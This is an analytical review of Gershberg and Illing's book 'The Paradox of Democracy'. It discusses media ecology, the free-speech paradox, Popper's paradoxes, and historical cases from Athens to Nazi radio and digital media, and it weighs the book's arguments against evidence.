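# The Paradox of Democracy: Zac Gershberg and Sean Illing on Free Speech, New Media and AI

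## The book, its authors and the ideas it builds on

*The Paradox of Democracy*, by Zac Gershberg and Sean Illing, is a history of communication from ancient Athens to social media. Its central claim is that democracy cannot exist without free expression, and that the same freedom lets people subvert democracy from within. Gershberg and Illing argue that this danger is greatest when a new medium, such as print, radio or television, changes how people persuade one another.

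Gershberg and Illing (2022) published *The Paradox of Democracy* with the University of Chicago Press on 16 June 2022, and a paperback followed in September 2023. They had sold it to the press with the subtitle *New Media and the Eternal Problems of Politics*, but the published subtitle is *Free Speech, Open Media, and Perilous Persuasion*. The change fairly reflects the book's contents, which include one argument about free speech and another about new media. Most of the chapters cover the history of media.

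### The authors and the chapter plan

Gershberg teaches journalism and media studies at Idaho State University. The author note in the paperback edition lists him as an associate professor.

Before becoming a journalist, Illing served as a paramedic in the US Air Force, earned a doctorate in political theory at Louisiana State University, and taught politics and philosophy. He then wrote for the online magazine Salon and joined the explanatory news site Vox in September 2016. Bayou Brief, a Louisiana news outlet that interviewed him early in his time at Vox, reported that he described himself as a "failed professor". When the book came out, he was Vox's interviews writer and the host of its podcast *Vox Conversations*. He later hosted *The Gray Area*, and an undated biography from the Tulane Book Festival lists him as a senior correspondent.

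Illing's current position is less clear. He was still hosting new episodes of Vox's *The Gray Area* in August 2026, and several from that summer dealt with AI. In October the podcast was still called *The Gray Area with Sean Illing*, but other people hosted every episode listed from 28 September to 23 November 2026. Vox gives no reason in the episode notes.

The book has an introduction, eight chapters and an epilogue. The chapters are in roughly chronological order, and most pair a period with the medium that was new at the time.

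| Chapter | Title | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The Bias and the Disruption | The theory of media behind the history |
| 2 | Mere Rhetoric | Public speech in Athens and Rome |
| 3 | The News-Print Revolution | Printed books and newspapers, up to the American and French Revolutions |
| 4 | The Rise of the Public(s) | The penny press and the telegraph in the nineteenth century |
| 5 | This Is Fascism | Cinema and radio in Europe between the wars |
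| 6 | Playing Checkers | Television and the high point of liberal democracy |
| 7 | The Death of Liberal Democracy | Misinformation and the digital public sphere |
| 8 | Democracy, If We Can Keep It | The present situation and what citizens can do about it |

In the titles and throughout the book, "liberal democracy" means democracy combined with minority rights, the rule of law and the peaceful transfer of power.

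### Media ecology

Gershberg and Illing explain democracy by starting with its media, whereas political scientists usually start with its constitution, parties and elections. They see democracy more as an open culture of communication than as a type of government, and if communication decides where a democracy goes, the media that shape it should be studied first. They draw on media ecology, the study of how the form of a medium shapes thought and social life. They even call it "the master political science", a phrase that the journalist Ezra Klein picked out when he interviewed Illing for his New York Times podcast on 26 July 2022. That episode, *The Mid-Century Media Theorists Who Saw What Was Coming* (2022), which Klein re-released as *Best Of: How TV, Twitter and TikTok Remade Our Politics* (2024), is Illing's fullest account in conversation of the theory behind the book.

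The oldest of the theorists is Harold Innis, a Canadian economic historian who turned to communication late in life. In *The Bias of Communication* (1951) he proposed that every medium favours either time or space. Stone and clay last but are hard to transport, so they suit priesthoods and traditions. Papyrus and paper are light, so they suit officials who must run an empire from a distance. Innis's "bias" is a tendency of the medium itself, whoever uses it, rather than a reporter's slant. Illing uses the word in the same sense when he talks about cable news.

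Marshall McLuhan, Innis's younger colleague at the University of Toronto, turned the idea into a slogan, "the medium is the message". He used "message" to mean the change of scale, pace or pattern that a medium brings into people's lives. His extreme example was electric light, which carries no content but changes when people can work and where they can gather. He thought content mostly distracts people from such changes, and compared it to "the juicy piece of meat carried by the burglar" to keep the watchdog busy, a line Klein quotes on The Ezra Klein Show.

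Illing explains McLuhan's idea by saying that the form of a medium determines its content. McLuhan's claim was broader, since a medium could change a society a great deal without much changing what people say through it. Illing gives the broader version later in the conversation, when discussing electronic media. A wheel extends the feet and a hammer extends the hand, but McLuhan held that electronic media extend the nervous system, so that a person can register events everywhere at once. Illing reads McLuhan's "global village" as a village the size of the world with the psychology of a very small town, where everybody watches everybody else, and so not as a utopia.

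Neil Postman, an American critic and educator, applied this to politics in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), and he is the theorist Illing relies on most. Asked to recommend three books, Illing put Postman's first and remarked that McLuhan is very hard to read. As Illing explains it, McLuhan told people to look at how things are expressed as well as what is expressed, and Postman added that how things are expressed determines what can be. Print is slow and linear, which suits it to abstract argument. Television uses images and action to appeal to viewers' feelings, and it takes little effort to watch. Postman enjoyed junk television, but he worried that news and politics had moved onto television and had to become entertaining to survive there.

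Postman's best-known example is that William Howard Taft, who won the presidency in 1908, could not have won it in 1980. By Ronald Reagan's time, in Illing's paraphrase, voters had stopped asking whether they agreed with a candidate and asked whether they liked him. John F. Kennedy was a television president before Reagan, but the medium was still young, and Postman thought that a new medium keeps some traits of the old one for a while.

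Klein accepts this for television but doubts that it holds for social media. Donald Trump won in 2016 as, in Klein's words, the most unpopular major-party candidate in the history of polling. Television may reward being liked, but social media seem to reward provoking any reaction, because opponents spread a politician's name as effectively as supporters do. Illing partly agrees. He suggests that attention may now matter more than optics, but he also thinks the internet is still amplifying a culture that television built. If the internet has its own bias, Postman's conclusions about television do not apply to it. His method is still useful, but somebody has to work out the new bias from scratch.

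Illing thinks Postman is a little romantic about print and that the contrasts media ecologists draw between one medium and the next may be "a little too neat". He also calls himself a soft determinist, which is relevant to the charge that the book treats technology as the main cause of political change.

### Sesame Street

Illing explained "the medium is the message" to Klein with the example of *Sesame Street*, which he borrowed from interviews Postman had given. The American children's programme, on air since 1969, uses puppets and songs to teach letters and numbers. Illing says that children learn to spell from it, "and that's great", but that they also learn that education and entertainment belong together, a lesson no scriptwriter put into the script. A generation that learned its letters this way, he says, came to expect education to be entertaining.

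Klein then made the point more sharply, citing an argument he had heard from Postman that people think the programme teaches children to love learning, when it actually teaches them to love television. Klein called this obviously right, though he said the programme "maybe does both", and added that he had used it to ease his own child into watching television.

The example explains the theory well. The spelling is the content and the expectation is the message, and the content can be excellent without changing the message. Illing then turns to programmes for adults. John Oliver's satirical news programme works only if it is funny, and the hosts of *Morning Joe*, a political talk show on cable, play the Rolling Stones before commercial breaks.

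The *Sesame Street* example is weak evidence. Neither man compares children who watched the programme with children who did not, and a taste for entertaining lessons could have come from many other places. The cause is also unclear. Illing says that television has to entertain "in order to capture an audience and sell ads", which attributes much of the pressure to advertising, but *Sesame Street* developed on public television, without commercial breaks. Either the medium itself creates the pressure to entertain (a small child can always wander off), or two different pressures produce the same result. The distinction matters in practice because a government can change how broadcasters earn their money much more easily than it can change what moving pictures do to an audience.

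A more modest example from the same interview may be better than the *Sesame Street* story. Klein and Illing each compare their own behaviour in different media. Klein notices that he tends to talk himself into an answer when he writes an article, can leave several answers standing on a podcast, and starts to anticipate the crowd's reaction on Twitter. Illing jokes that he is the worst version of himself on Twitter and finds podcasting liberating. These are only self-reports from two professionals, but unlike the *Sesame Street* story, they compare the same person in different media, which is the comparison needed to test the theory.

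### Cable news, and why "the media" does not exist

In a summary of *The Paradox of Democracy* that he recorded for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service, Illing applies the theory to a familiar complaint about American journalism, that it is politically biased. He says the real bias of Fox News and MSNBC (since renamed MS NOW) is one they share and comes from the cable format, although viewers see Fox as biased to the right and MSNBC to the left. On both channels, a host introduces a topic, pundits try to spin the conversation their way, and the programme moves to the next segment.

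The format favors conflict. Illing told Klein that selling conflict is part of the news business, especially on television, and that the practice became fully established in the 1990s with cable news and horse-race election coverage. Audiences who watch enough of it come to believe that politics *is* a contest between two teams. A viewer who switches from Fox to MSNBC for balance hears different opinions but still sees politics presented as that contest.

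That is a real insight, but "real bias" overstates it. Two channels can share a format and still leave their audiences with very different beliefs about an election or a vaccine, which the format cannot explain. Klein was more careful in his question to Illing. He said that watching one channel does differ from watching the other, but that they also have something in common, which McLuhan would have thought more important. It is also debatable whether the panel of pundits is part of the *medium*, since cable can carry an uncut parliamentary debate too. The panel is a convention that suits channels with many hours to fill and advertisers to please, and a channel could drop it without changing its technology.

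Illing defines media as whole environments for communication, each with economic and technological incentives that steer what appears in it. He therefore objects to the phrase "the media". He points out that the word is plural, and notes that McLuhan spoke of the medium. In his view, people who complain that "the media is biased" treat a newspaper, a cable channel and a social network as one agent and judge it by its content. They therefore overlook the differences that a media ecologist wants to study.

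The advice to avoid the phrase "the media" is sound but hard to follow. In the interview with Klein, Illing says that "what the media thinks it's doing is not really what it's doing", meaning that reporters believe they defeat lies by exposing them but often spread them further. He needs the collective noun because newspapers, websites and broadcasters share this habit. A ban on the phrase makes it harder to name faults that belong to a profession working across several media rather than to a single medium.

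The plural leads Illing to propose that secondary schools teach media ecology, or how each technology affects its users and which styles of speech and persuasion it favours. He expects this to help more than civics lessons, though he told Klein that he was not especially optimistic that it would work well.

### Reception

The book reached both general and academic readers. The paperback prints extracts from Kirkus Reviews, The Boston Globe, the library-review magazine Choice, a review on the scholarly database Project MUSE and L. M. Sacasas's newsletter The Convivial Society, though publishers pick such extracts for their praise. Longer reviews include Arc Digital's *Can the Information Age Handle Democracy?* and Yotam Ophir's *Zac Gershberg and Sean Illing, The Paradox of Democracy* (2023), in the International Journal of Communication. The conservative blog Hot Air replied to Klein's interview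 on the day it appeared, with *Sesame Street, TikTok and the future of democracy*. Klein released the interview again on 13 December 2024, five weeks after Trump won his second term. The election had felt to him like "the peak of the TV-ification of politics", since Trump had risen as a reality-television character and was now choosing a Fox News weekend host to run the Pentagon and a television doctor to run Medicare and Medicaid. According to the written notes to The Ezra Klein Show, McLuhan and Postman "uncannily predicted" all this, but in his spoken introduction Klein thought it had gone beyond anything they would have predicted.

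## The argument that free speech both creates and endangers democracy

The paradox in the book's title does not depend on McLuhan or Postman. Someone could reject everything they wrote about media and still accept it, because it follows from a definition of democracy and a few claims about persuasion. The argument has four premises:

1. Democracy is an open culture of communication, in which anyone may try to persuade anyone.
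2. In such a culture persuasion decides what happens, whether or not the persuasive claim is true.
3. People who want to end democracy are as free to persuade as everyone else.
4. No rule can remove that danger without also removing the openness.

If all four are true, the freedom that makes democracy possible also lets citizens destroy it, and nobody can rule this out in advance. The two claims about persuasion are hard to dispute. Gershberg and Illing state the first strongly, writing that "persuasion, not truth, reigns supreme", but their argument needs only a much weaker claim. True claims may well persuade more often than false ones, but the danger remains as long as false ones sometimes win. The definition of democracy and the claim about rules are more doubtful.

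### Isegoria and parrhesia

The Greeks had two words that are now translated as "freedom of speech". The book's introduction, reprinted in WBUR's *The paradox*, defines *isegoria* as the right of citizens to take part equally in public discourse, and *parrhesia* as the right of individuals to say anything they want, whenever they want and to whomever they want. Gershberg and Illing write that isegoria created the political environment of democracy and that parrhesia "actualized it". They seem to mean that an equal right to address the assembly is only a procedure until someone uses it to say things that others don't want to hear.

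Free speech protects unwelcome opinions, including the opinion that democracy should be abolished. The orator Demosthenes observed that Athenians could criticise their own constitution and praise Sparta's, while Spartans could praise only their own. Cato Unbound rightly cites this contrast as evidence of how free Athens was. But Sparta was an oligarchy, so Athenians were also free to recommend oligarchy to an assembly that could vote for it.

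Illing described the two ideas as "dueling conceptions" of free speech when Margaret Sullivan, then a media columnist at the Washington Post, interviewed him for Vox's *Free speech is essential for democracy. Could it also be democracy's downfall?* (2022). The political theorist Teresa Bejan's *Two Concepts of Freedom (of Speech)* (2020) similarly traces modern disputes, including those on university campuses, to a conflict between isegoria and parrhesia. Someone who cares mainly about isegoria wants everyone to get a turn, and may welcome a time limit or a rule against shouting others down, even though someone who cares mainly about parrhesia will probably call those rules censorship. Bejan calls parrhesia a licence, while Gershberg and Illing call it a right. The difference is significant because a community can withdraw a licence when it loses patience with the holder.

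### Democracy and liberal democracy

Illing told Sullivan that democracy and liberalism are "very different things". Democracy is the decision to open the public sphere and let people speak. Liberalism adds the protections for minorities and the law, along with the institutions and habits that sustain them. According to the introduction, people conflate the two because they hold a "folk theory" of democracy, in which citizens elect leaders to carry out their preferences and the resulting government more or less serves the majority while respecting minorities and the law. Gershberg and Illing argue that this respect comes from liberalism. In a September 2022 guest essay for the New York Times, *The Greatest Threat to Democracy Is a Feature of Democracy*, they call such norms "just conventions that matter only to the extent that citizens care about them".

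The distinction also explains their claim that the age of liberal democracy is over. Illing meant that a period has ended, the postwar decades in which a small number of editors and broadcasters could keep public debate within agreed norms. He told Sullivan that he would never claim liberal democracy is dead. In *The Democratic Paradox*, an essay that overlaps with the introduction, Gershberg and Illing go further and say that nearly all democracies until now have been "democracies in name only", because institutions checked popular passions and controlled the flow of information.

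Separating democracy from liberalism is useful because it lets an observer say that a government has stripped a minority of its rights with the voters' approval. The two are much harder to separate in the case of free speech. The right to speak matters most to people who disagree with the majority, since a majority rarely needs protection for its own opinions. Protecting those who disagree is part of what Gershberg and Illing call liberalism, so an open culture of communication already includes at least one minority right. Without that right, the openness lasts only as long as the majority tolerates dissent.

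### Socrates and the vote of 411 BC

In 399 BC, a jury of 501 Athenian citizens convicted Socrates of impiety and corrupting the young, as Goldstein recounts in *Making Athens Great Again*. Kirkus Reviews (2022) quotes *The Paradox of Democracy*'s description of his death sentence as "democracy's original sin". Gershberg and Illing stress that Socrates asked the jurors to ignore his manner of speaking and consider only the truth, and that free speech does not work that way.

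The trial of Socrates is decent evidence that persuasion can beat truth, at least for those who think he was innocent. It is odd evidence for the claim that people can use free speech to end democracy. A majority used its power to silence one man, and the democracy carried on for most of the next eight decades.

The case fits the argument better if the Athenians executed Socrates for teaching Critias, as the orator Aeschines claimed to another jury about half a century after the trial. Critias, a former associate of Socrates, had been a leader of the Thirty, the oligarchs who ruled Athens with Spartan backing in 404 and 403 BC. If Aeschines was right, the jurors were trying to protect their democracy from a dangerous speaker, and the execution became its most famous disgrace. That would support the fourth premise, that a democracy cannot remove the danger without damaging its openness.

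The other Athenian case looks simpler. Illing and Gershberg write that nothing forbids a democracy to vote itself out of existence, as the Athenian assembly "famously did". In 411 BC, with the war against Sparta going badly, the assembly handed power to a council of four hundred oligarchs. According to Thucydides, a politician named Pisander told the assembly that Persia would pay for the war if Athens changed its constitution and took back the exiled general Alcibiades. When people objected loudly, he asked what other hope they had, and they gave way. The Persian money never came. So far this fits the book's argument, since a false promise persuaded free citizens to give up their freedom.

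But Thucydides also reports that, before the decisive vote, members of oligarchic clubs murdered Androcles, a leading democrat, and others who stood in their way. People who spoke against the plan were often found dead, and the rest stopped speaking. The frightened assembly that finally voted met outside the city walls, and its first act was to suspend the law under which any citizen could prosecute the proposer of an illegal decree.

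So fear mattered as well as persuasion. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, another of Illing and Gershberg's examples, followed a similar course. He won the French presidency in 1848 with a famous name and a promise of order, then used the army to stay in power when his term was running out. In both cases persuasion brought the enemies of democracy close to power, and they used force once persuasion was no longer enough. This is a serious danger, but it differs from a people persuading itself to accept tyranny, because laws against murder and mutiny address the use of force.

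### Free speech without elections, and elections without free speech

Ophir predicted in his review that some scholars would reject the book over its definition of democracy. They would deny that open communication is sufficient and insist that democracy also requires an elected government that represents the majority and protects minorities.

Hong Kong in the 1980s supports their point. It had a combative press and plenty of open argument about politics, but London appointed the governor and residents directly elected none of the legislators, so they could not replace the government. Hardly anyone thinks colonial Hong Kong was a democracy, which suggests that an open culture of communication is not enough to make one.

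Gershberg and Illing's best reply is that their argument never needed openness to be sufficient for democracy. In the introduction they write that the usual description of democracy, with its voting rights and its laws, "isn't wrong so much as narrow", and that democracies require "more than just voting", which implies that they require voting. In *The Democratic Paradox* they say that democracies "cannot exist without an open communication environment", because citizens could not otherwise deliberate, and the publisher's description also calls free speech a necessary condition. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Illing describes democracy in the classical sense as people using their voice "to obtain and exercise power", which Hong Kong's residents could not do.

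Other passages are harder to square with this reply. Ophir quotes the book as saying that democracy "is simply open society and its consequences", which, read alone, suggests that democracy is nothing more than openness. The sensible fix is to add a clause to the first premise, so that it defines democracy as an open culture of communication *in which persuasion can change who governs*. Gershberg and Illing can then accept the elections that Ophir's critics want while still rejecting the safeguards for minorities. The example of Athens supports them, since few people would deny that it was a democracy merely because it lacked a bill of rights.

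Elections under closed media are an easier case for the book. In March 2024 Russian officials credited Vladimir Putin with about 87 per cent of the vote, in a country where the state controlled national television and had driven independent news outlets into exile. Russians voted, but the opposition had little chance to persuade them. Gershberg and Illing's definition excludes this from democracy for the right reason, but other theorists had already recognised that reason. The political scientist Robert Dahl listed freedom of expression and alternative sources of information as democratic requirements in *Polyarchy* (1971), alongside free and fair elections. Gershberg and Illing's complaint in the introduction that almost every major work reduces democracy to institutions and practices is therefore somewhat unfair, unless free expression counts as one of the institutions.

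### Where a democracy ends

Ophir reports that Gershberg and Illing think a democracy can turn illiberal and still be a democracy, even when voters choose an autocratic leader. In their view, it dies when such leaders attack open communication itself, for example by shutting out or intimidating the press, putting pressure on universities or breaking up protests by force. In their Times essay, Illing and Gershberg give Myanmar, where the army overthrew the elected government in 2021, as an example of a democracy dying quickly, and Russia under Putin as an example of one dying slowly.

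This test has the advantage of giving early warning. A government usually has to silence its critics before it can safely rig an election, so citizens will notice trouble sooner by watching the newspapers than by watching elections.

The definition also has a gap. Suppose a president loses an election, persuades officials to throw out the result, and leaves every newspaper free to denounce him. Communication remains open, but the voters no longer decide who governs. Ophir takes the book to treat the storming of the US Capitol and aggressive gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party) as parts of the democratic game, and he finds that view dark. The view is also mistaken, at least about a successful attempt to overturn an election. If the definition also requires that persuasion be able to change who governs, democracy ends in this case too. Myanmar also fits the amended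 definition better, since the generals acted without persuading voters, who had already rejected the party the generals backed.

### Popper's paradoxes, and whether this is one

The phrase "paradox of democracy" is older than Gershberg and Illing's book. Karl Popper (1945), the Austrian-born philosopher, used it in a note to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* for the possibility that a majority will decide that a tyrant should rule. He credited the idea to the German philosopher Leonard Nelson. In the same note he described two related paradoxes, which *Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (2012) summarises: total freedom lets the strong suppress the weak, and unlimited tolerance leads to the disappearance of tolerance.

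Popper's version is close to a real contradiction. Someone who believes that the majority ought to rule must obey a tyrant the majority chooses, but must also oppose him, because the majority ought to rule. Popper resolved this by giving up the principle. He thought "Who should rule?" was the wrong question, and that democracy is better understood as a set of institutions that let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. On this view, a majority that votes for a tyrant makes a terrible mistake, but democratic principle doesn't require anyone to obey it. Popper was still defending this view in a 1988 article for The Economist, where he again declined to define democracy as the rule of the people.

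Gershberg and Illing describe an ongoing risk, though they call it a contradiction that cannot be resolved. Free speech allows democracy to exist and sometimes helps to end it, and both can be true. They also call their book descriptive, and a description of what people may do with their freedom contains no instructions that could conflict. They often use the language of risk in the introduction, where they call free expression "potentially harmful" and write that new media "often" undermine democratic politics.

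Calling the danger a contradiction rather than a risk matters because it implies that people can only live with it, not make it larger or smaller. Some democracies have lasted for generations and others for a few years, and anyone who thinks of the danger as a contradiction has no particular reason to ask why.

Arc Digital's reviewer contrasts the book's argument with the paradox of tolerance. The reviewer says that liberals who appeal to the paradox believe a clear line separates irrational, intolerant views from reasonable ones, and so expect to keep bigots out of respectable debate. Gershberg and Illing think this is far too optimistic. The review is right about the book, but its account of the paradox fits Popper poorly, because he mostly drew the line at conduct. An extract in China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies* argues that he wanted to tolerate all sorts of ideas and resist only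 attempts to shut down debate by force. Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* also denies that he advocated censorship. Both slightly understate the limits he would have put on speech, because his note on the paradox also proposes making incitement to intolerance and persecution a crime, like incitement to murder.

Popper's limit on tolerance would have applied to the murderers of Androcles but not to Pisander, who made a bad argument in the assembly. Gershberg and Illing have the stronger argument here, because a patient enemy of democracy can obey every law against violence until he holds office.

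### Whether rules can help

Gershberg and Illing conclude that hoping for "reliable guardrails" against dangerous or deceptive speech is a liberal fantasy. This conclusion depends heavily on the word "reliable". No rule will remove the danger entirely, but the same is true of nearly every danger. The practical question is whether a rule can *reduce* the danger without doing too much harm, and the fourth premise does not answer it.

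Theorists of "militant democracy" have long studied this problem. In *Antidemocratic Participation Revisited*, Ghorayeb builds on Alexander Kirshner's *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) and asks whether a democracy can restrict anti-democratic participation without contradicting itself. Germany's 1949 constitution bars amendments that would abolish democratic government and allows the Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. West Germans lost some openness but continued to debate almost everything else. The bans may not have done much to save the country's democracy, which prosperity and allied troops also helped protect, but they show that a democracy can give up a little openness without giving up all of it.

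Gershberg and Illing could answer that a rule works only as far as people are willing to enforce it. The Athenians had a law against illegal decrees, and the assembly suspended it when it got in the way. That is a good answer to anyone who expects a constitution to be enough on its own. Still, a rule might delay the harm long enough for a democracy to get through a bad year.

The historian Fara Dabhoiwala, who discussed free speech with Illing in September 2025, raises a more basic difficulty by arguing in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Historian Fara Dabhoiwala Says Absolute Free Speech Never Really Existed* (2025) that free speech has always been a "weaponized slogan". The article opens with Brendan Carr, who called free speech "the check on government control" in 2023. As chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Carr publicly threatened broadcasters in September 2025 over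 remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel.

If Dabhoiwala is right, no society has ever had the fully open culture in the first premise, because somebody always decides who may speak and about what, as the Athenians did when they excluded women and slaves. Gershberg and Illing partly concede this with their remark about democracies in name only. But if every democracy limits speech, then limits on speech cannot by themselves be what ends one. A slogan can still refer to something real, and Athens was more open than Sparta. But openness is then a matter of degree, and defenders of democracy have to argue about particular limits, which is probably more useful than arguing about a paradox.

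### The remedies

The Paradox of Democracy presents the problem as permanent, and the remedies Illing proposes are modest. He wants schools to give lessons in media. He also told Sullivan that democracy needs participation, borrowing John Stuart Mill's distinction between active and passive citizens. People who feel like spectators of politics, he argues, become members of a democratic community only by discussing and acting together. He wants the federal government to subsidise local newspapers, though he admits that local print will never again be the main source of news. Citizens trust local news more than national news, he says, because it is closer to their own experience, while national politics on cable and social media reduces everything to left against right. Finally, he asks for an ethical commitment to tolerance, minority rights and truth, values that "we bring" to democracy because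 it does not supply them.

Ophir also suggests that people change their attitude and ask, like the communication scholar Elihu Katz, what they can do with the media instead of what the media do to them.

Gershberg and Illing compare the effort to sustain democracy to the task of Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a boulder up a hill forever. Democracy is the boulder, and citizens give the task meaning by accepting it as theirs. The comparison describes civic duty rather well, but it is too gloomy about the danger, because democracies, unlike the boulder, do not always fall. Some have lasted for a century, and there is good reason to study how their citizens sustained them.

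Kirkus Reviews complained that the book offers no blueprint and that its few suggestions, including the revival of local newspapers, are "overfamiliar". The suggestions are familiar, but that is not much of an objection to a remedy, and a blueprint would contradict the rest of the book. A more serious problem is that newspapers dependent on federal subsidies would be an easy first target for leaders who turn against open communication, which is how Gershberg and Illing say a democracy ends. A subsidy would be safer if it followed each reader's choice of newspaper and no official could withhold it. Such a rule would also protect open communication, but their argument gives them little reason to look for guardrails of this kind.

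## The historical case that new media destabilize democracies

Gershberg and Illing think that free speech exposes a democracy to subversion at any time, and that the danger grows when a new medium arrives. Most of their book is historical evidence for the second claim. In the introduction, they write that media "continually evolve faster than politics", which produces recurring instability. They add that a society becomes more susceptible to "demagoguery, distraction, and spectacle" as its media become more widely accessible.

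The claims about speed and access predict different things. If the problem is speed, a democracy should be unstable for a while after a new medium appears, then recover as parties, courts and voters get used to it. If the problem is access, a country where anyone can publish should remain more vulnerable than one with three television channels, even after people have adapted. Gershberg and Illing seem to hold both views. They also accept that new media do democracy some good, because the same access that helps a demagogue find an audience lets ordinary citizens take part in politics.

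"Accessible" is also ambiguous, since a medium can be open to audiences or to speakers. Cheap printing made it easier both to read and to publish, while radio let millions of people listen but only a handful speak.

The table sets out their cases.

| Medium | What it gave democracy | What it damaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical rhetoric | The means of public debate in Athens and Rome | Honest debate, as crowd-pleasing deception hastened the collapse of both |
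| Print | The Enlightenment and the democratic revolutions of the eighteenth century | Political order afterwards: a bitter partisan press in America, the Terror in France |
| Penny press and telegraph | Fast, cheap news that helped spread liberal norms across Europe | Deliberation, which gave way to nativism and nationalism |
| Cinema and radio | A more accessible mass culture | Democracy itself, where fascists used them to overwhelm it |
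| Television | A direct view of elected representatives | Political argument, which lost ground to branding and sound bites |
| Internet | A chance for anyone to publish and organise | Shared facts and solidarity |

Some of these rows are much weaker than others. Sophistry alone doesn't explain the collapses in the first row, since Macedonian troops ended Athenian democracy in 322 BC and Julius Caesar had an army as well as rhetorical skill.

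The print row is more useful because it allows a comparison between America and France, which both had revolutions and newspapers full of abuse. Arc Digital's reviewer notes that the book is unsentimental about the American founders. The Federalists used state power against Jefferson's supporters, and Jefferson, once in office, complained about a scandal-mongering press. Yet the United States survived this kind of press, while France went through the Terror. Gershberg and Illing say that America "was able to negotiate" its partisan press, which describes the difference without explaining it. France was also at war with much of Europe and short of bread. Since both countries had the printing press, it probably doesn't explain why their outcomes differed.

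### Morse and the telegraph

On 24 May 1844 Samuel Morse sent the words "What hath God wrought" by telegraph from Washington to Baltimore. He hoped his invention would "bind man to his fellow man in such bonds of amity" that wars would end. In their summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Gershberg and Illing call the world that followed "Morse's Macrocosm". Photography preserved moments, and the telegraph let people read about faraway events while they were still news. Gershberg and Illing argue that connecting people in this way stirred up nationalism, which led to anger at immigrants and to war, and began a lasting obsession with political celebrity.

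Politicians used the telegraph line immediately. The first messages coincided with the party conventions in Baltimore, and when the Democrats there nominated Senator Silas Wright for vice-president, he declined by telegraph from Washington. The delegates trusted the machine so little that they sent a committee to ask him in person.

The telegraph also contributed to a war. In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, shortened a telegram about a conversation between his king and the French ambassador until it read like an exchange of insults, and released it to the newspapers. France declared war within a week. But Bismarck was willing to go to war, and neither Prussia nor Napoleon III's France was much of a democracy. The episode is better evidence about media and nationalism than about media and democracy.

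The timing is a bigger problem for Gershberg and Illing's explanation. They report that Morse spent part of the 1830s writing paranoid attacks on Roman Catholics for the New York Observer, a religious weekly his brothers had founded, and ran unsuccessfully for mayor of New York. They offer this as a reason he should have known better than to expect harmony. But it also shows that he could spread nativism through a weekly newspaper years before anyone could send a telegram. The nationalist revolutions of 1848 likewise spread across Europe before electric telegraph lines connected most of its capitals.

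Gershberg and Illing could instead blame cheap newspapers, the other medium in the row, which came before the telegraph. They could also plausibly say that the telegraph amplified a nationalism it had not created, but that is a smaller claim than the one in their introduction, where the rhetoric of the period "would eventually lead Europe toward World War I". The war began seventy years after Morse's message, a gap the introduction covers with the word "eventually".

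It is also odd to count nationalism only as a harm. Morse supported the Poles who wanted independence and a democracy of their own, and for them nationalism was a demand for self-government.

### Fascism as a means to power

Historians have long debated the "fascist minimum", the features a movement must have to count as fascist. Gershberg and Illing mostly avoid this debate by treating fascism more as a means to power than as a form of government. In their account, fascism occurs when mass media collide with mass politics and a propaganda campaign aims to overcome democracy.

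According to Arc Digital, the book also follows the historian Roger Griffin, who defines fascism as "populist palingenetic ultranationalism", a popular nationalism built on a myth of national rebirth. This definition fits with the account of fascism as media spectacle if the spectacle promotes national rebirth. Mussolini promised to recapture the glory of Rome, and Hitler promised a return to German greatness. But the two accounts would classify some politicians differently, and Griffin's is the safer test because nearly every modern election campaign is a media spectacle of some kind.

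Mussolini is the book's first example, but he fits its definition better than its theory of new media, since Gershberg and Illing say he relied on a Milanese newspaper and open-air rallies. They also say that the March on Rome of October 1922 "never even happened", because the prospect of it was enough to make Italy's leaders hand him the government. This slightly oversimplifies events. Thousands of Blackshirts, his paramilitaries, did gather outside the city, and they paraded through it once the king had appointed him. They had also spent two years beating up socialists and wrecking newspaper offices, so Italians had good reason to take the threat seriously. As in Athens in 411 BC, fear caused some of what the book attributes to persuasion.

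More importantly, newspapers and speeches in public squares were not new in 1922. Regular radio broadcasting in Italy began in 1924, as did the film institute that made the regime's newsreels. So the first fascist takeover happened without radio and with little help from cinema, the two media that the book pairs with fascism. The best reply is that the audience was new. Italy had given nearly all adult men the vote only a decade before, and a mass electorate may give an old medium the effects of a new one. In that case, though, the disruption came from the expansion of the vote rather than from a new medium.

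The German story starts similarly. Hitler's 1923 coup attempt in Munich was a disaster, and he used his treason trial to mock the democracy that was trying him. After about another decade of propaganda, conservatives who thought they could control him invited him into government. By then Germany did have radio, and economists have measured its effects.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared Nazi support in places with more and less access to radio. Richer and more urban places had more radio sets and also voted differently, so they used the strength of the radio signal, which depends on transmitters and terrain, to isolate the effect of listening.

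They found that after the Weimar government introduced pro-government political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. The broadcasts turned pro-Nazi after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and the effect reversed in the campaign for the last competitive election that March.

In their introduction, Gershberg and Illing call cinema and radio "essential platforms" for the fascists. This looks wrong about radio's role in the Nazis' rise to power in Germany. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, which made them the largest party in parliament, and radio slowed their rise for most of that time. After they took control of the government, radio helped them recruit party members and turn Germans against Jews.

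The result also fits poorly with the claim about access. Weimar radio was a closed system under state supervision, and the Nazis got very little airtime before 1933. Keeping them off the air seems to have helped until they took office and inherited a working national propaganda network. An open medium would have let the Nazis speak earlier but might have been harder for them to seize. German radio therefore supports Gershberg and Illing's distrust of guardrails against dangerous speech better than it supports the argument about openness.

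### What the research on digital media shows

There is far more evidence about the internet. In *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022) found 496 articles that met their criteria among the 3,509 their search returned. From these they took 354 reported associations between digital media use and the ten political outcomes researchers had studied most, such as trust in institutions, participation and polarization. They recorded whether each association was good or bad for democracy.

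People who use digital media more participate more in politics, from sharing messages to joining protests, and they probably know somewhat more about it. They also tend to trust institutions less, and most studies link digital media to more polarization, populism and hate. Participation and demagoguery seem to rise together, which is close to what Gershberg and Illing would predict.

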